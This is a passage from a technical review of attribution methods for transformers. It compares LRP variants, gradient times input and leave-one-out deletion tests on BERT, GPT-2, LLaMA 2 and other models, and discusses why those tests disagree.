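$$\text{LOO}_t = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } t).$$

Deleting each token in turn from a five-token sentence takes six forward passes, one for the full sentence and one for each deletion. In a purely linear network, each token's leave-one-out effect equals its LRP score. Researchers usually measure how close the two remain in a transformer by correlating them within each text and averaging the correlations over many texts.

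This correlation depends on the sizes of the scores, and one large effect can dominate it. Suppose deleting each of the five tokens on its own lowers $f$ by 0.3, 1.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The invented scores have the wrong sign for "cabinet", but their correlation with these effects is still 0.92, because both lists have a large number for "keys" and small ones elsewhere.

### Early results on text classifiers

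Unlike most later studies, the 2022 tests by Ali and colleagues separate the LN rule from the AH rule. Their insertion test, described earlier with the AH rule, started from an empty input, which for text was a sentence made entirely of "UNK" (unknown word) tokens.

A second test deleted tokens in order of absolute score, starting with those closest to zero, and measured the squared change in the logits. It checks whether tokens with almost no relevance have little effect on the logits. The table gives the results of both tests on two sets of film reviews, the single sentences of SST-2 and the much longer reviews of IMDB.

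| Method | Insertion, SST-2 (higher is better) | Insertion, IMDB | Deletion error, SST-2 (lower is better) | Deletion error, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| AH rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| LN rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

Most of the gain in the insertion test comes from the LN rule. On IMDB, this rule accounts for 0.015 of the 0.019 total improvement, and the AH rule alone makes the scores slightly worse.

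The AH rule does better in the deletion test. On SST-2, the LN rule alone lowers the error by 0.32, and adding the AH rule lowers it by another 0.22. The LN rule alone reduces the deletion error on all nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. The AH rule alone reduces it on six and increases it on three, but adding the AH rule to the LN rule helps on all nine. Freezing the attention weights seems to work more reliably when the divisors are frozen too.

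Gradient times input is far better than random scores on these classifiers, whereas on GPT-2's agreement sentences it did no better than chance. The position of the normalizations may explain the contrast. The text classifiers started from BERT, which normalizes after each sublayer. Attention in a BERT block therefore reads vectors whose lengths still matter relative to one another, so lengthening one token's vector increases what other positions take from it. GPT-2's normalization before attention removes this effect, so gradient times input can detect a token's influence through the first attention layer in BERT but not in GPT-2. (BERT also normalizes its embeddings before the first block, so this holds only for scores taken after that step.)

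### LLaMA 2

If that explanation is right, gradient times input should also fail on large decoders that normalize before each sublayer, such as LLaMA 2. Achtibat and colleagues included gradient times input in the LLaMA 2-7b comparison described earlier, which measured the area between the two deletion curves on IMDB reviews and Wikipedia articles.

| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
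| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The reported margins between gradient times input and random scores are about 0.05 on IMDB and 0.13 on Wikipedia, so the two are barely distinguishable. CP-LRP scores about two thirds of the way from gradient times input to AttnLRP on IMDB, and slightly further on Wikipedia.

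Only part of the remaining gap comes from attention. In the ablation described earlier, AttnLRP's attention rules account for about 15 percent of its total improvement over gradient times input on each dataset. The rest comes from MLP rules that GPT-2 doesn't need.

A method from outside the LRP family, which combines attention weights with their gradients, scored higher than CP-LRP on Wikipedia (9.79) and slightly lower on IMDB (1.61).

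For the vision transformer, the two treatments of attention scored almost the same, and the choice of rule for the linear layers mattered much more. CP-LRP rose from 2.53 to 6.06 when Achtibat and colleagues replaced the basic linear rule with one that gives extra weight to contributions of the same sign as the output. They saw no comparable noise in language models and kept the basic rule there. LLaMA 2 is more than four times the size of GPT-2 XL, but its near-zero result for gradient times input fits well with the GPT-2 results on the agreement sentences.

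### Leave-one-out on BERT

You et al. (2025) compared the two LRP variants on BERT-base classifiers for SST and IMDB. They deleted each token by masking it in every attention head, then recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. Their baselines were integrated gradients and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers. They didn't include gradient times input, so their results can be used to rank the two variants but not to measure how much either improves on it.

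| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST / IMDB | Area between curves, SST / IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 / 0.00 | 0.12 / −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.35 / 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 3.14 |

CP-LRP correlates much better with leave-one-out on SST, but the two variants are nearly tied on IMDB. On the deletion curves, AttnLRP is slightly ahead on SST and CP-LRP is slightly ahead on IMDB. The better variant on SST also depends on the order of deletion. AttnLRP is better at finding tokens whose early removal lowers the logit (0.05 against 0.22, lower is better), while CP-LRP is better at finding tokens that can be removed early without lowering it much (1.00 against 0.88, higher is better).

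You et al. attribute CP-LRP's advantage to the softmax rule. Their comparison can't fully isolate that rule's effect, because CP-LRP also drops the half rule at the product of attention weights and values, which doubles the relevance returning through the values relative to the residual stream. One could test the softmax rule separately by keeping the half rule and discarding the relevance that reaches the attention weights.

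#### What masking does to one head

A single attention head shows why the softmax rule might nevertheless be at fault. Masking position $s$ removes its value from the sum, and the softmax spreads its weight over the remaining positions in proportion to their own weights. If $f$ is linear in the head's output, $f$ falls by

$$R(o) - \frac{R(o) - a_s u_s}{1-a_s} = \frac{a_s\,(u_s - R(o))}{1-a_s}.$$

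The numerator is the ordinary gradient with respect to the attention score $e_s$, so the softmax gradient has the right sign for this kind of deletion. This should help AttnLRP. But AttnLRP multiplies the gradient by $e_s$, and adding a constant to all the attention scores changes $e_s$.

In the head with attention scores of 2 and 0 and values of 3 and 1, masking the first position lowers the output by 1.762, and masking the second raises it by 0.238. AttnLRP assigns a relevance of 0.105 to the first key and zero to the second. Changing the scores to 0 and −2 leaves the attention weights and both masking effects the same, but AttnLRP then assigns the 0.105 to the second key instead, even though masking that position raises the output.

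The AH rule avoids this error by giving the keys no relevance, but it still gives the second position the misleading positive score noted earlier. The algebra for one head can't show which error is more common in BERT.

#### Freezing the attention weights in some layers

You et al. also started from AttnLRP and froze the attention weights in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, freezing them in the last six layers raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from freezing them in all 12. Freezing them in the first six layers raised it only to 0.29. Freezing them in a single layer raised it to at most 0.32, with layer 10.

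They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The correlations on IMDB don't support this. Freezing the weights in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and freezing them in the first seven raised it to 0.30. But freezing them in the last two layers also increased the area between the curves, from 6.36 to 6.67.

The ablation also suggests how unstable the area is on SST. Freezing layer 1 by itself raises AttnLRP's area from 0.83 to 0.87, but freezing it in addition to layers 2 to 12 lowers the area from 0.98 to 0.79. The difference of 0.04 between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is small compared with that drop, so it would be unwise to rank the variants by it.

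You et al. divided each set of scores by its sum, which could also affect the correlations. A negative sum reverses every sign in the set and with it the sign of the correlation. CP-LRP's total stays close to the explained logit apart from the biases' share, while AttnLRP's total can drift further because the softmax absorbs relevance. Recomputing the correlations without the division would show whether this matters.

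The difference on SST is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show which variant is better, even for BERT. On the agreement sentences, AttnLRP found the subject more often than CP-LRP in BERT-base but less often in GPT-2.

### The missing test on GPT-2

No published deletion test on GPT-2 appears to compare gradient times input with either LRP variant. The closest models in size with such results are Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, described above, where AttnLRP clearly beat gradient times input and CP-LRP's results were mixed.

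Recent work on decoders has mostly compared other methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, which weights each token's value vectors by a gradient and by how well its keys match the query. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Huang and Chan compare it with gradient times input and seven other baselines, but not with LRP.

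One test deletes 5 percent of the tokens at a time and records how often the model's answer flips. A higher average is better. Over three classification datasets, gradient times input averaged 0.26 on both models, while random scores averaged 0.23 and 0.24. A second version of the test restores tokens instead, and a lower average is better. Gradient times input averaged 0.14 on both models, while random scores averaged 0.21 and 0.22. No method in the comparison did much better than gradient times input at restoring.

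This looks inconsistent with the near-random result on LLaMA 2, but the two studies may not have computed the same quantity. The main metrics of Huang and Chan require scores between 0 and 1, but a signed sum can fall outside that range. If they used the length of the vector of products instead of its sum, their version would resemble the gradient norm, which carried far more information about GPT-2's subjects than gradient times input did. Their results for the plain gradient are similar, at 0.15 and 0.14 in the restoring test. The result is therefore weak evidence about the signed scores.

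*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares AttnLRP with gradient times input on transformers that process gene data. AttnLRP was more faithful in all three reported comparisons, scoring 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140, while gradient times input scored −0.600, −0.121 and 0.268. In one of the models, replacing the AttnLRP rules with the AH rule barely changed the ranking of the genes (the rank correlations were 0.999 and 0.946). This fits the pattern that the attention rule matters less than the other repairs, but gene data differ greatly from English sentences.

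### Why deletion tests disagree

Deleting tokens leaves damaged text such as "The to the cabinet", which was rare in GPT-2's training data, so a fall in $f$ may come partly from the damage itself. Using the area between two curves removes some of this error. If every deletion in the five-token example lowered $f$ by an extra 0.1, both averages would fall by 0.3 and the area would still be 2.44. The correction fails when the damage depends on which token is missing. For example, deleting a subject noun disrupts the grammar more than deleting an adjective.

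#### What replaces the token

The studies above delete tokens in different ways, so their numbers aren't comparable. Ali and colleagues replaced tokens with "UNK", You and colleagues masked them in attention, and Edin, Csordás and colleagues replaced them with spaces. The "UNK" method doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2, which has no token for unknown words because it can build any text from smaller fragments.

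Another option is to replace the input vector with zeros. Gradient times input seems designed to estimate the effect of this change, since it multiplies the gradient by the vector's distance from zero. But the estimate can hardly work in GPT-2, because almost all of the change in output happens when the vector is already close to zero, and the gradient at the original input contains no information about that change. With the normalization input (1, 2, 6) from earlier, the third output is 1.389. Shrinking the vector to 1 percent of its length lowers the output only to 1.374, while setting it to exactly zero lowers the output to 0.

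For the agreement sentences, a less disruptive replacement is to change "keys" to "key". This leaves an ordinary sentence and removes only the information about number, which is what $f$ measures. The method doesn't generalize easily, since few words in a film review have such an obvious counterpart.

#### Tokens that stand in for each other

Leave-one-out misses repeated evidence because it deletes only one token at a time. If a text mentions the plural subject twice and either mention is enough to keep $f$ at 2, both leave-one-out effects are zero. Giving each mention a score of 1 would therefore not improve a method's correlation with leave-one-out effects. The method would still do well on the deletion curve, where both mentions are deleted first and $f$ drops to 0 after two steps.

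The BERT results contain signs of this. Ranking tokens by their leave-one-out effects gave a smaller area under the curve than either LRP variant, and on IMDB less than half the area, which suggests that these effects are not the best guide to what a model uses. Reviewers often repeat their verdict in a long review, so redundancy is a plausible cause. The IMDB curves were also computed by removing tokens in blocks of 16 to save computation, while leave-one-out scores come from removing one token at a time, and this difference may explain part of the gap. Either way, a low correlation with leave-one-out is weaker evidence against an attribution method on long texts than on short ones.

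#### How much text is missing

Some newer tests delete tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the tokens' scores. In the version that Huang and Chan criticize, a token with a score of 0.8 has a 0.8 probability of staying in the text. A method that gives generally high scores therefore keeps more of the text and looks better for that reason alone. On IMDB with Llama, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while gradient times input kept 19. Random scores also got the better test result, 0.132 compared with 0.086.

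Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, taking the square roots of 0.81 and 0.09 gives 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the mean from 0.45 to 0.6. With this correction, gradient times input moved narrowly ahead of random scores on the same data, 0.570 to 0.551.

#### Fixed or recomputed attention

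Huang and Chan run their test in two forms, and the difference is relevant to CP-LRP and AttnLRP. In one, the model recomputes its attention weights for the text with tokens deleted. In the other, it reuses the weights from the original text, so a deleted token can affect the output only through the information it carried.

Reusing the attention weights makes the AH rule's assumption true by construction. CP-LRP should do well there, and any advantage of AttnLRP should appear only when the model recomputes its attention. Running both forms of the test on GPT-2 would show how much of the disagreement between the variants comes from tokens that redirect attention. Starting with the agreement sentences would take little compute, since they are short and leave-one-out on the whole set would need only a few hundred thousand forward passes.
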